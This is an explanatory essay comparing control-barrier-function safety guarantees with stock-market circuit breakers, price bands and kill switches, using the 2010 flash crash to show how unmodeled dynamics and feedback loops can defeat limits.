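# Market circuit breakers and interacting trading algorithms as a test of safety guarantees under unmodeled dynamics

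## What an invariance guarantee promises and what it assumes

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading in a whole market, or in one security, after the price has moved by a set amount. The 2003 survey *Critical Market Crashes* recounts that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the three major American stock exchanges agreed to install such rules after the crash of October 1987. Exchanges elsewhere have similar rules. Other controls limit the prices at which trades may execute, or the orders that a firm may send. All of these controls are meant to keep a complicated system within bounds while people trade in it, directly or through computer programs, for their own reasons.

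In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, this aim is called forward invariance, which means that a system that starts inside a given set of states never leaves it. Engineers prove this property for cars, aircraft and robots, and some researchers now want to apply the method to artificial intelligence. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies the method to conversations between people and language models. Every such proof depends on a model of the system. Exchanges have enforced their limits for decades without a full model of the traders, so their history is useful for studying what happens to a safety limit when the model is incomplete.

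### States, safe sets and the barrier condition

The state of a system is the list of quantities that, together with whatever acts on the system from now on, determines its future behaviour. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes. Engineers write this rule as dx/dt = f(x, u), meaning that the rate of change of the state x depends on x and on a control input u, such as pressure on the brake. The safe set contains the states that a safety rule permits. A function h defines this set by being positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the rule is to stay at least three metres from a wall, h is the distance to the wall in metres minus three.

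*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of safety used here to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced it in 1977 for computer programs. Safety means that bad things do not happen. A proof of invariance does not establish whether good things eventually happen, which is a separate property called liveness.

The mathematics is older. In the 1940s Nagumo showed that, for a well-behaved h, a set is forward invariant exactly when h is not falling at any point of the edge. This is correct but gives a controller little to work with, since the condition applies only once the state has reached the edge. The modern barrier condition covers the whole set:

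dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero, but a linear function is the most common choice. The closer the state gets to the edge, the more slowly it must approach. This is enough because e^(αt)h can never decrease, as multiplying both sides by e^(αt) and rearranging shows. So h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which keeps shrinking but stays above zero. A function h is a control barrier function if some control input can always meet the condition.

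*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) gives an example simple enough to work by hand. An object moves along a line toward a target at 0 metres. There is a wall at 1 metre, and the object must stay beyond the 3-metre mark. Its own controller heads for the target at a speed, in metres per second, of half the remaining distance. A safety filter passes that command on if it meets the barrier condition with α = 3, and otherwise substitutes the fastest approach the condition allows. The two speeds are equal at 3.6 metres, so the filter changes nothing while the object is farther out than that. Once the object is closer, the filter makes it approach the 3-metre line ever more slowly, without reaching it.

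This object can change its speed at will, which real objects cannot. Suppose instead that its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second each second. At 2 metres per second it then needs 2 metres to stop. If it is moving towards the line at that speed from only 1 metre away, its position is still permitted, but no control can stop it in time. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the states that a rule permits from the set, often smaller, in which a controller can keep the system. Finding that second set is hard. When the control has limited strength, someone has to verify that a workable safe action exists at every state in the set (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*).

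### A small drift that the model omits

Let x be the distance to a limit, and let the system approach that limit as fast as the barrier condition permits, so that dx/dt = −αx. If the starting distance is x₀, then x(t) = x₀e^(−αt), so x never reaches zero.

Now add a slight, constant drift toward the limit, of size δ, that the designer left out of the model. The real system follows dx/dt = −αx − δ. Its solution is

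x(t) = (x₀ + δ/α)e^(−αt) − δ/α

which reaches zero at t = (1/α) ln(1 + αx₀/δ). With α = 1, x₀ = 1 and δ = 0.1 this comes to ln 11, or about 2.4 units of time. According to the model, the system is at that moment still 0.09 away from the limit and will never get there.

At the start, the drift is only a tenth of the speed the model predicts. But the predicted speed falls toward zero as the system nears the limit and the drift does not, so at the limit only the drift remains. A drift of 0.01 puts the crossing at 4.6 units of time, and a drift of 0.001 puts it at 6.9. Making the model ten times more accurate therefore delays the crossing by only about 2.3 units, and any drift above zero still breaks the original guarantee.

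The example is a hard case because the system approaches the limit as fast as the condition allows. A slightly slower approach would have absorbed the drift. Ames and colleagues stress that when noise or modeling errors force a system out of the safe set, a barrier controller drives it back. Here that correction balances the steady drift at x = −δ/α, which is 0.1 beyond the limit, so the breach stops growing there. A breach of that size is a nuisance if the limit marks a comfortable following distance, but a collision if it marks a wall. Stronger versions of the barrier condition build in a margin for such errors, but they require a further assumption about how large the errors can be.

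### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

The drift violated the assumption that the designer knows the dynamics. The guarantee also assumes that the measurements of the state are correct, that the control acts in time and as intended, that other people don't change their behavior because the limit exists, and that the safe set covers everything that matters.

A designer may know that a drift exists but not how large it is, in which case more data will narrow the range. It is more serious if the equation for the dynamics has no drift term at all. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), a paper on robots and similar machines, makes this distinction and argues that better-calibrated probabilities cannot make up for missing variables, omitted relations or a wrong model structure. It recommends keeping safety conclusions conditional on stated assumptions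 and checking during operation whether those assumptions still hold.

Measurement errors do the same damage as errors in the dynamics. If a gauge in the example overstates the distance by 0.1, a controller that aims for dx/dt = −x produces dx/dt = −(x + 0.1) instead. This has the same effect as the earlier drift of 0.1, so the system again crosses the limit at 2.4 units of time. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) use this equivalence to prove their results in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, treating a wrong estimate of the state as a wrong control input. They add that a standard barrier function requires exact knowledge of the true state, which practical systems often lack.

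A correct decision can also arrive too late. According to *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), the filter "has no authority" until the delay has passed, because the inputs for that period are already on their way. An object 0.1 from the limit and approaching it at a speed of 0.5 will cross if the delay is longer than 0.2. Digital controllers measure the state only at intervals, and Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) note in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* that a system can break its limit between measurements. In one of their simulations, the controller's design ignored a delay of one step, but the filter still kept the system within bounds once it looked further ahead than the delay. This approach presumes some idea of how long the delay might be. Moon and colleagues also list component failures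 and large outside disturbances among the ordinary causes of breaches.

Engineers seldom have to think about the fourth assumption, because a wall does not move closer to a car that has good brakes. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) is unusual in stating a version of it. The paper computes an upper bound on the probability that an AI agent using software tools does something harmful and irreversible. The bound holds for any agent behind the paper's filter, provided the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it. The paper's example is a file system, which carries out a "delete" command identically for every user. Surroundings that adapt to the agent's identity are excluded. Markets adapt to much more than identity. *Critical Market Crashes* reports an argument that a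 trading halt can raise risk because traders who expect one will trade ahead of it. If so, the limit itself produces a drift toward the limit, and that drift appears just where the earlier example showed the system to be weakest.

What the safe set should cover is more a matter of judgment than of measurement. The theorem guarantees only the condition that h expresses. Baheri and Wei prove that a filter that forbids every action except stopping always meets their safety requirement, and they call it "safe and useless". A closed stock exchange likewise satisfies any limit on price moves, but investors who need cash that afternoon cannot get it. *Critical Market Crashes* mentions that France, Switzerland and Israel had stringent circuit breakers and also some of the largest cumulative losses in the 1987 crash. This shows that a country can have both strict trading limits and large losses, though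 it cannot show that the breakers did harm, since those markets differed in many other ways.

### How trading works

An exchange matches buyers and sellers through an order book, the list of unexecuted buy and sell orders at each price. The bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will accept. A limit order is an instruction to trade at a stated price or better, and it waits in the book if nobody will take the other side. A market order trades immediately at whatever prices are available in the book. The SEC's investor guide *Types of Orders* cautions that a market order is sure to execute but not at any particular price, and that the investor may not get the last traded price.

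For example, suppose buyers have orders in for 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.98 and 1,000 at $9.50. A market order to sell 600 shares uses up the orders at $10.00 and $9.98, then sells its last 100 shares at $9.50. That single order lowers the price by 5 percent, without any news about the company, because nobody had an order waiting between $9.98 and $9.50. Stop-loss orders, a third common type, can then add to the fall. Each becomes a market order once the price reaches a level the investor chose beforehand, so a falling price sets off new selling.

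Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb orders without the price moving much. Much of it comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the gap between the two prices. When risk rises, they can widen the gap, offer to trade fewer shares or, as far as their obligations to the exchange allow, withdraw. High-frequency traders are firms that use computers to send and cancel orders within fractions of a second and usually hold what they buy only briefly. Many of them act as market makers. An execution algorithm carries out one large order for an investor by splitting it into small pieces and sending them out according to a rule, such as keeping them at a fixed share of all trading in that stock.

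An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a basket of assets, often the stocks in an index, and its shares trade on an exchange like a stock. The share price stays close to the value of the basket mainly because specialized firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can do this only while both are trading and their prices are reliable.

### Where the comparison with control theory is loose

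In control engineering terms, a market's state would include prices, the order book, and every trader's holdings and cash. The dynamics would be whatever all the traders do next, and the controller would be the exchange or regulator. This is only an analogy, because there is no agreed equation for how a market moves. A market episode can show which of the barrier theorem's assumptions failed and how, but it cannot refute the theorem, which is a mathematical result.

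The two mismatches that matter most are price jumps and randomness. The barrier condition limits a rate of change, which is undefined when a price goes from $9.98 to $9.50 in one step. A step-by-step version, which Paredes Salazar and colleagues also use, requires h to keep at least a fixed fraction of its previous value after each step, but this helps only if the controller can govern the size of the next step. Randomness usually weakens the guarantee too. *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (2025), which uses barrier conditions to manage a portfolio tied to American stock prices and their volatility, notes that the guarantee may then hold only with high probability.

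The other mismatch is that market participants have aims. Ramnauth and colleagues face a mild form of this problem in their work on conversations. Their equation includes users' unpredictable behavior in a term for uncertainty from outside the system. They do not claim absolute guarantees, partly because the system can only estimate its state and partly because social norms are hard to turn into exact rules. Treating people as a source of noise may be reasonable in a casual conversation, but it is much less reasonable for a trader who knows the level that triggers a halt and could lose money by acting too late, because that trader's behavior depends on the limit.

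Some researchers use barrier functions literally in finance. The hedging paper bounds the hedger's own holdings and how fast they change, both of which the hedger sets directly. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead protects a portfolio's drawdown, its fall from its highest value so far. If the portfolio peaked at 100 and now stands at 85, the drawdown is 15 percent, and under a ceiling of 20 percent the barrier function equals 0.05. The trading program forecasts returns cautiously, as their recent average minus a multiple of their recent variability, and chooses holdings that should keep the barrier function above zero. But the drawdown also depends on prices that other people set, and a fall worse than the forecast can push it past the ceiling before the program can act. An exchange is in the same position. It can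 refuse to execute a trade at a forbidden price, and to that extent it controls trade prices as directly as a hedger controls its holdings, but it cannot ensure that the market will be orderly.

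## What circuit breakers, price bands and kill switches keep within limits

Exchanges and brokers use five main kinds of control. Two stop or restrict trading in the United States when prices move too far, a third is a similar control used in Europe, and the other two apply to individual traders' orders.

| Control | What it measures | Trigger | Action | How trading resumes | What it leaves free |
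|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 index against the previous day's close | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 percent | Stops all trading in stocks and stock options | By auction after at least 15 minutes, or the next day after a 20 percent fall | How far prices fall after reopening |
| US price band | A share's price against its five-minute average | Offers or bids stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Blocks trades outside the band, then pauses the share for five minutes | By auction | Unfilled orders, slower falls |
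| European volatility auction | The price of the next trade against earlier prices | The next trade would fall outside a set range | Replaces continuous trading with an auction | Once the auction has produced a price | The size of the price move |
| Pre-trade limit | An order's price and size, and total exposure | An order exceeds a limit | Rejects the order | The next order gets a fresh check | The combined effect of permitted orders |
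| Kill switch | A trader's orders, exposure or connection | A person's decision, or a breached limit | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | Someone switches trading back on | Positions the trader already holds |

### A price band at work

American exchanges set price bands under a joint scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). The LULD Plan's website gives the rules for regular trading hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Each band surrounds a reference price, the average price of the share's trades over the preceding five minutes. The reference price changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1 percent, and each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds. For shares of large companies that closed above $3 the day before, the band extends 5 percent above and below the reference price. For most smaller companies above $3 it extends 10 percent, and cheaper shares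 have wider bands.

A large company's share with a reference price of $50 may trade up to 5% above or below that price, from $47.50 to $52.50. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the limit doubles to 10%, or $45 to $55.

Suppose heavy selling uses up every buy order down to $47.50, the lower edge of the band. The best remaining bid is $47.30, but no exchange may execute a trade at that price. A seller willing to take $47.30 can offer the shares no lower than $47.50. Once the lowest offer reaches that edge, the share enters a limit state. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at $47.50 or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all US venues, which it can extend by another five minutes. The auction that reopens trading can set a price below $47.50. The same steps apply at the upper edge, with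 buyers and sellers reversed.

The scheme has a band to handle erroneous trades and momentary gaps in liquidity, and a pause to accommodate "more fundamental price moves", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2014). The 15 seconds before a pause are in effect a test to tell these apart. If someone has mistyped an order, buyers should take the cheap shares within seconds, but if the company has just announced a large loss, they won't. Most limit states end without a pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses that year, or about one pause for every nine limit states.

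### What an exchange controls and what it hopes for

An exchange can keep executed prices inside a band whatever traders do, because a trade on the exchange happens only when its computers match a buyer with a seller. They can always refuse to match an order, however strong the buying or selling pressure, so the exchange needs no model of the traders. The guarantee still depends on the exchange's equipment calculating the right reference price and applying it promptly.

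But the guarantee covers only the price at which trades execute. Suppose an investment fund needs to sell 10,000 of the $50 shares, and the buy orders within the band total 4,000. The fund sells 4,000 shares and still holds 6,000. No trade has executed below $47.50, but at that moment nobody is willing to pay $47.50 for the remaining shares. The price of completed trades no longer reflects the fund's unmet need to sell.

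Liquidity can also disappear while the band holds. Suppose the best bid for the share is $47 and the lowest offer is $51. The bid is outside the band, so a seller cannot trade immediately, but the offer is well above the lower edge, so there is no limit state. The rules call this a straddle state. The LULD Operating Committee counted 1,038,459 of them in 2025, about a third in the first 15 minutes of the trading day. The committee treats them as a sign of how much liquidity is available, not as a fault in the scheme, which is reasonable because the bands were working as the rules require. Most were probably brief. In the last quarter of 2025, shares of smaller companies spent 2.27 percent of those first 15 minutes in a straddle state, against 0.03 percent for large ones.

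The band also moves with the average price. If the $50 share trades just above $47.50 for five minutes, its average price falls to about $47.50, and the new lower edge is about $45.13. Six such steps can take the price to about $36.75 in half an hour, a loss of more than a quarter, with every trade inside the band in force at the time. So the bands limit how fast a price can fall but set no floor for the day. *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge into correction* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares lost about 14 percent on 20 November 2026, which the rules do not forbid.

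The scheme also does not apply to options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, or to the company's shares on a foreign exchange. Traders can act on the same information in both markets.

In a 2026 letter about amending the LULD Plan, the exchanges write that they believe the mechanism has reduced the harm from sudden price movements. They may well be right, but testing this claim about consequences would require estimating what would have happened without the bands. It is much easier to check the trading records for trades outside a band.

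### Halting the whole market

Market-wide halts depend instead on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and only a fall in the index triggers them. The NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three thresholds, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent from the previous close. If the index closed at 6,000, the thresholds for the next day are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. If the index reaches either of the first two between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., trading stops for at least 15 minutes. If it reaches the third at any time, trading ends for the day. Each of the first two can halt trading only once a day, so if the market reopens after a 7 percent halt, the next halt comes at 13 percent below the previous close.

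Nasdaq's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Frequently Asked Questions* describes the halt as a procedure that the stock, options and futures exchanges coordinate. Futures are contracts to trade something at a later date, and futures on the S&P 500 let traders bet on the whole index at once. During the halt, traders can still send many kinds of order to a share's home exchange and cancel them. An auction then matches the accumulated orders at a single price. On the NYSE, a designated market maker may run the auction by hand if conditions require it, so some shares reopen later than others. A share that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. stays closed until the closing auction.

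Here the exchange enforces only a 15-minute halt in trading. It does not control the index the way it controls trade prices under a band, so the index can go wherever buyers and sellers take it once trading resumes.

In March 2020, the 7 percent threshold halted the market on four days. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the present rules permanent, reports that the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and that all S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Some options exchanges reacted more slowly, and about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. A small control delay of this kind can break a safety guarantee in a machine, but an exchange has the unusual advantage of being able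 to void trades.

On all four days the index then fell further, to lows of 8.01, 9.58, 12.18 and 9.83 percent below the previous close. The halts are meant to give people time to assess the situation, and an informed seller may still want to sell, so the further falls don't mean the halts failed.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed the market. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers found that second-to-second movement in quoted prices fell or levelled off after the halts, and the NYSE concluded that the halts had calmed trading. The SEC approved the rules and found no sign that the halts had done harm, but it called the evidence on calming inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at or near the start of the trading day, one of them a second after the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. American stock prices also normally move most at the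 opening and settle as the day goes on, even without a halt. For some shares, the movement increased after trading resumed.

The routine tests check only whether firms' systems can receive the messages that stop and restart trading. In *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026), NYSE Regulation reminded certain member firms that they must join at least one industry-wide test a year, and announced one for 11 April 2026. These tests don't show how a firm's traders would behave during a real halt. The exchanges can learn that only when a halt occurs, and the 2022 order requires them to send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt.

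### Comparing bands and halts in a simulation

Price limits and trading halts can't be compared cleanly in real markets because too many other things change at the same time. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) therefore uses an artificial market with 1,000 simple trading programs and one stock, whose true value is always 10,000. The programs take turns placing one-share orders based on the gap between price and true value, the recent trend and a random element. The simulation measures time in turns.

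Mizuta and Yagi compared a price limit with a trading halt in a simulated market. Between turns 30,000 and 60,000, each order has a 15 percent chance of becoming a mistaken sale at the best available bid. The price falls, and some programs then begin to place stop-loss sales, which become rarer as each program has time to reconsider what the stock is worth. The price limit raises any sell order below the lowest permitted price to that price, while the halt temporarily stops all ordering and cancelling. Both rules have the same two settings, the price change allowed and the period over which the rule measures it. Mizuta and Yagi ran 35 combinations of these settings 100 times each and recorded how far the price fell on average.

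Both rules helped only if the rate of change they allowed was lower than the rate of the fall, about 0.052 per turn. When they allowed a change of 100 over 10,000 turns, or 0.01 per turn, the average fall was 315 under either rule. With the loosest settings it was 2,054, presumably the same as with no rule. American price bands have the same weakness, because a slow enough decline never reaches them.

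The halt did better than the limit when the rules measured price changes over shorter periods. With a permitted change of 20 over 2,000 turns, the price fell by 302 under the limit and by 207 under the halt. Mizuta and Yagi attribute the difference to unfilled sell orders, which pile up at the lowest permitted price and expire only after 10,000 turns. If the limit moves down before then, a new pile forms below the old one, and the price has to rise through all of them to recover. To test this explanation, they changed the limit to delete orders outside the range instead of moving them, and the gap between limit and halt shrank from 95 to 3.

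The explanation does not cover all the paper's results. The paper describes the two rules as almost equally effective over long periods, but with a permitted change of 500 over 20,000 turns, the average fall was 906 under the limit and 503 under the halt. Deleting the orders barely helped, as a gap of 392 remained. Something other than the piles must be causing the larger fall when the limit is wide.

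The design also favours the halt. The mistaken selling ends at turn 60,000 even if the market is closed for part of that time, so a halt removes some of the mistaken orders just by letting time pass. Bad news about a company does not expire in this way. The programs also do not respond to how close the price is to the limit, so they cannot rush to trade before it takes effect. Mizuta and Yagi claim an advantage for halts only when the problem is erroneous orders in individual stocks. Their experiment is most useful for showing how a rule that holds the price in place can let unfilled orders build up and affect the market later.

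### Auctions in place of pauses

European exchanges mostly apply their safeguards to individual shares, and many respond to a sharp price move by switching from continuous trading to an auction. On Xetra, the electronic market of the Frankfurt exchange, the system compares the price of the next possible trade with two ranges. One surrounds the most recent trade price and catches sudden jumps. The other surrounds the price from the last auction and catches smaller moves that add up. If the next trade would fall outside either range, it does not execute, and an auction begins. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders for a few minutes, and then the exchange matches as many as it can at one price.

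The auction price may be outside the range whose breach triggered the auction. If a share last traded at €50 and the lower limit was €47.50, the auction can still produce a price of €46, and trading continues from there. The exchange controls how the market reaches the new price, but not the price itself. Instead of sellers racing to hit the next bid, the auction gives buyers a few minutes to submit orders, though they may not do so.

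European Union law requires trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large short-term price move, but each venue sets its own thresholds. A rival venue may therefore keep trading a share while its home exchange holds an auction, although traders often hold back without their main source of prices.

### Limits on orders and kill switches

A pre-trade limit applies before an order reaches the market. A broker's system might reject any order that is priced more than 5 percent away from the last trade, is for more than 10,000 shares, or would take a client's total exposure above $2 million. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to run such checks.

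The three checks catch different mistakes. An order entered at $500 instead of $50 fails the price check. But if a faulty program sends 1,000 separate orders to buy 100 shares at $50, each order passes the price and size checks because it is worth only $5,000, even though the orders total $5 million. Only the exposure check stops them, after the first 400 orders reach $2 million, and only if it counts waiting orders as well as executed ones.

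This control resembles the safety filters of control engineering more closely than a market halt does, since it checks each action before it takes effect. It protects the firm's own exposure, which the firm can limit directly. The control can't prevent a hundred firms from selling the same share in the same minute, each within its limits.

A kill switch cancels the orders that a trader or program has waiting in the market and blocks new ones. It is meant for cases where someone has already lost confidence in that trader or program. Kill switches differ mainly in who operates them. A trading firm can have one for a single program or all its trading, its broker can cut off the firm as a client, and an exchange can cut off a member. A person has to trigger some of them, while others act automatically when losses or exposure pass a limit. Many exchanges also offer to cancel a firm's orders automatically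 if its connection fails, since the firm can then no longer withdraw outdated prices. Trading usually resumes only when an authorised person switches it back on, which gives staff time to look for the fault.

Kill switches do not reverse completed trades. If a faulty program has bought 200,000 shares at $50, the firm still owns $10 million of stock even if the switch works perfectly, and a 3 percent fall in the price would cost it $300,000. The switch may also block the sales that would reduce this risk, unless staff have another way to trade. If the firm is a market maker, cancelling its orders removes bids and offers that other traders were relying on. The switch usefully limits what the firm can do next, but its effect on everyone else depends on who remains in the market.

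### How the American thresholds came about

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that the markets for stocks, stock options and index futures had behaved as one market, and recommended circuit breakers that covered all three. Later that year the SEC approved the first rules, which would stop trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

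At the time, these falls equaled about 12 and 19 percent. Share prices then rose for years while the rule stayed the same, and by July 1996, according to the SEC, falls of 250 and 400 points equaled only 4.5 and 7 percent. The permitted range had shrunk by more than half, though no one had decided to narrow it. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but these were still fixed in points, so the range would shrink again if prices kept rising.

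On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for the first time under these rules. The market reopened after half an hour and kept falling until it was down 550 points, or 7.18 percent. The industry concluded that declines of this size did not justify a halt. New rules in 1998 set the thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 percent, a tacit admission that the old point-based thresholds had been set on the assumption that the market's level would hardly change.

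Percentage thresholds corrected that mistake, but the rules were still designed for deep declines across the whole market and did not cover a slightly shallower one that was over within minutes. On 6 May 2010 the market fell 9 percent and rebounded. Trading in index futures paused automatically for five seconds that afternoon, but the market-wide breaker never operated because its first threshold was 10 percent. In 2012 the SEC approved lower thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent, shorter halts, daily recalculation of the thresholds, and a change of reference index from the Dow to the broader S&P 500. It approved the price bands for individual shares on the same day.

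After March 2020 the exchanges kept the circuit breaker thresholds but changed related procedures. S&P 500 futures now resume trading five minutes before a halt ends, so that people pricing shares for the reopening have a futures price to refer to. The review also looked at how the index value reaches the exchanges. Three data centres calculate the S&P 500, but there was no fully independent backup, and the index provider said it intended to set one up. If the index value were wrong or missing, a breaker would fail even if its threshold were well chosen.

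There is little evidence for any particular threshold. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent or more within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the exchanges' study of the 2020 halts. The market did not come close to the 20 percent threshold in March 2020, and the SEC acknowledged having no data on how traders would respond to a halt at that level.

The newest limits are based on even less experience. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) reported that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca expected to open for overnight trading on 6 December 2026. Before then, four alternative venues handled overnight trading, which made up about 0.9 percent of US share volume according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands for the hours from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., using the official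 close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The bands run from 20 percent below the lower of these two prices to 20 percent above the higher. A share that closed at $50 and last traded at $48 as of 7:45 p.m. can trade between $38.40 and $60 all night.

Unlike the daytime bands, these don't move, so they set a floor, but the price can fall to it in one step. Trading doesn't pause automatically, though the listing exchange may halt a share for the rest of the night, for instance if traders keep placing orders outside the band. The exchanges chose 20 percent to match the limits already in use on the alternative venues, and they intend to replace these rules once they have collected data on night trading.

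## The 2010 flash crash: separate algorithms in one feedback loop

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what traders and journalists called the flash crash. Computer programs did much of the trading, but the official explanation does not require any of them to have malfunctioned. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave that explanation in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They released preliminary findings within two weeks of the crash and final ones on 30 September, according to the document list in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

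### The afternoon of 6 May

The day had begun with bad news about the European debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. The buy orders waiting in the order book for the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. Waiting buy orders for SPY, an ETF that holds the shares in the same index, had fallen less, from about $275 million to $220 million.

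At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The staffs did not name the company, but according to a New York Times article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), it was Waddell & Reed of Kansas, using a selling program supplied by Barclays Capital. Waddell & Reed set the program to sell at a target rate of 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

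The company had made one other sale at least this large in the preceding year. For that sale it combined manual trading with several programs that took price, time and volume into account, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries probably bought the first contracts. Some longer-term investors also bought, as did arbitrageurs, who bought the E-mini when it was cheap and sold SPY or the underlying shares at the same time. High-frequency traders as a group rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. Once they had accumulated about 3,300, they cut their holdings by about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Over the same period they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of all E-mini volume. Volume rose, so the mutual fund's program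 sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes, and the arbitrageurs' selling pushed SPY down by about as much.

The steepest part of the fall came next, when the price dropped another 1.7 percent in about 15 seconds. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. By then, buy orders waiting in the E-mini totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

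### The feedback loop in a toy model

A program that sells a fixed share of volume relies on high volume as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. This sign is usually fair, but on 6 May it was misleading because volume was very high while the order book was nearly empty. In testimony to the US Senate, Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME's parent company, reported that 28 percent of the day's trading in the June E-mini contract took place between 2 and 3 p.m. Volume counts every trade, and the same contract can change hands many times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it.

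A toy model shows how this can turn into a loop. Suppose the program sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, and each contract it sells is traded m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If V(t) is the total volume in minute t and B is the volume that has nothing to do with the program, then

V(t) = B + 0.09·m·V(t−1)

The program's sales raise the volume, which raises the program's sales a minute later. If 0.09m is less than 1, each round adds less than the one before, and volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09m). If 0.09m is greater than 1 (m above about 11), each round adds more than the last, and volume grows without bound. The table uses an invented figure of 10,000 contracts a minute for both B and the volume in the minute before the program starts.

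| Trades per contract sold (m) | Volume per minute settles at | Minute in which the program finishes selling 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 76th |
| 5 | 18,182 | 47th |
| 10 | 100,000 | 16th |
| 12 | No fixed level; keeps growing | 11th |

The program follows the same instruction in every row. Whether it takes over an hour or eleven minutes depends only on what other traders do with the contracts after it has sold them. Going from 5 trades to 10 already makes the sale almost three times as fast, so crossing the threshold at 11 is less important than it might seem. A test on recorded data would show none of this, because the recorded volume stays at 10,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does. The program would sell a steady 900 a minute and finish after about 83 minutes.

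Even a constant error in a gauge can break a safety guarantee. Volume was a worse gauge because its error grew when the program acted on the reading.

The model leaves a lot out. In reality, m changes from moment to moment, and it can't be measured directly from trading records because one E-mini contract is indistinguishable from another. Dividing the 27,000 contracts that high-frequency traders exchanged by the 200 they kept doesn't give m either, because the 27,000 came from many sellers. Volume also can't grow forever, if only because the program stops after 75,000 contracts.

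The model also omits prices. Trading contracts back and forth does not reduce the number that someone must eventually hold, so the price has to fall until someone is willing to hold them. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings for longer than a few minutes sold more than 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 from the mutual fund's program. Investors who were increasing their holdings bought only about 50,000. The selling was about 15 times, and the buying about 10 times, the level in the same 13 minutes of the previous three days. Arbitrageurs and short-term traders had to take the remaining 30,000, and the short-term traders were unwilling to hold many for long.

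### Every program could meet its own specification

The sell program was set to trade at 9 percent of recent volume, so it was working correctly when it sped up as volume rose. High-frequency traders as a group stayed within their usual three or four thousand contracts. An arbitrageur who bought the E-mini and sold an equal amount of SPY had little exposure to the market's direction. The staffs' figures are totals for whole groups, so they can't prove that every firm kept within its own limits, but the same sequence of events could have happened if every firm did.

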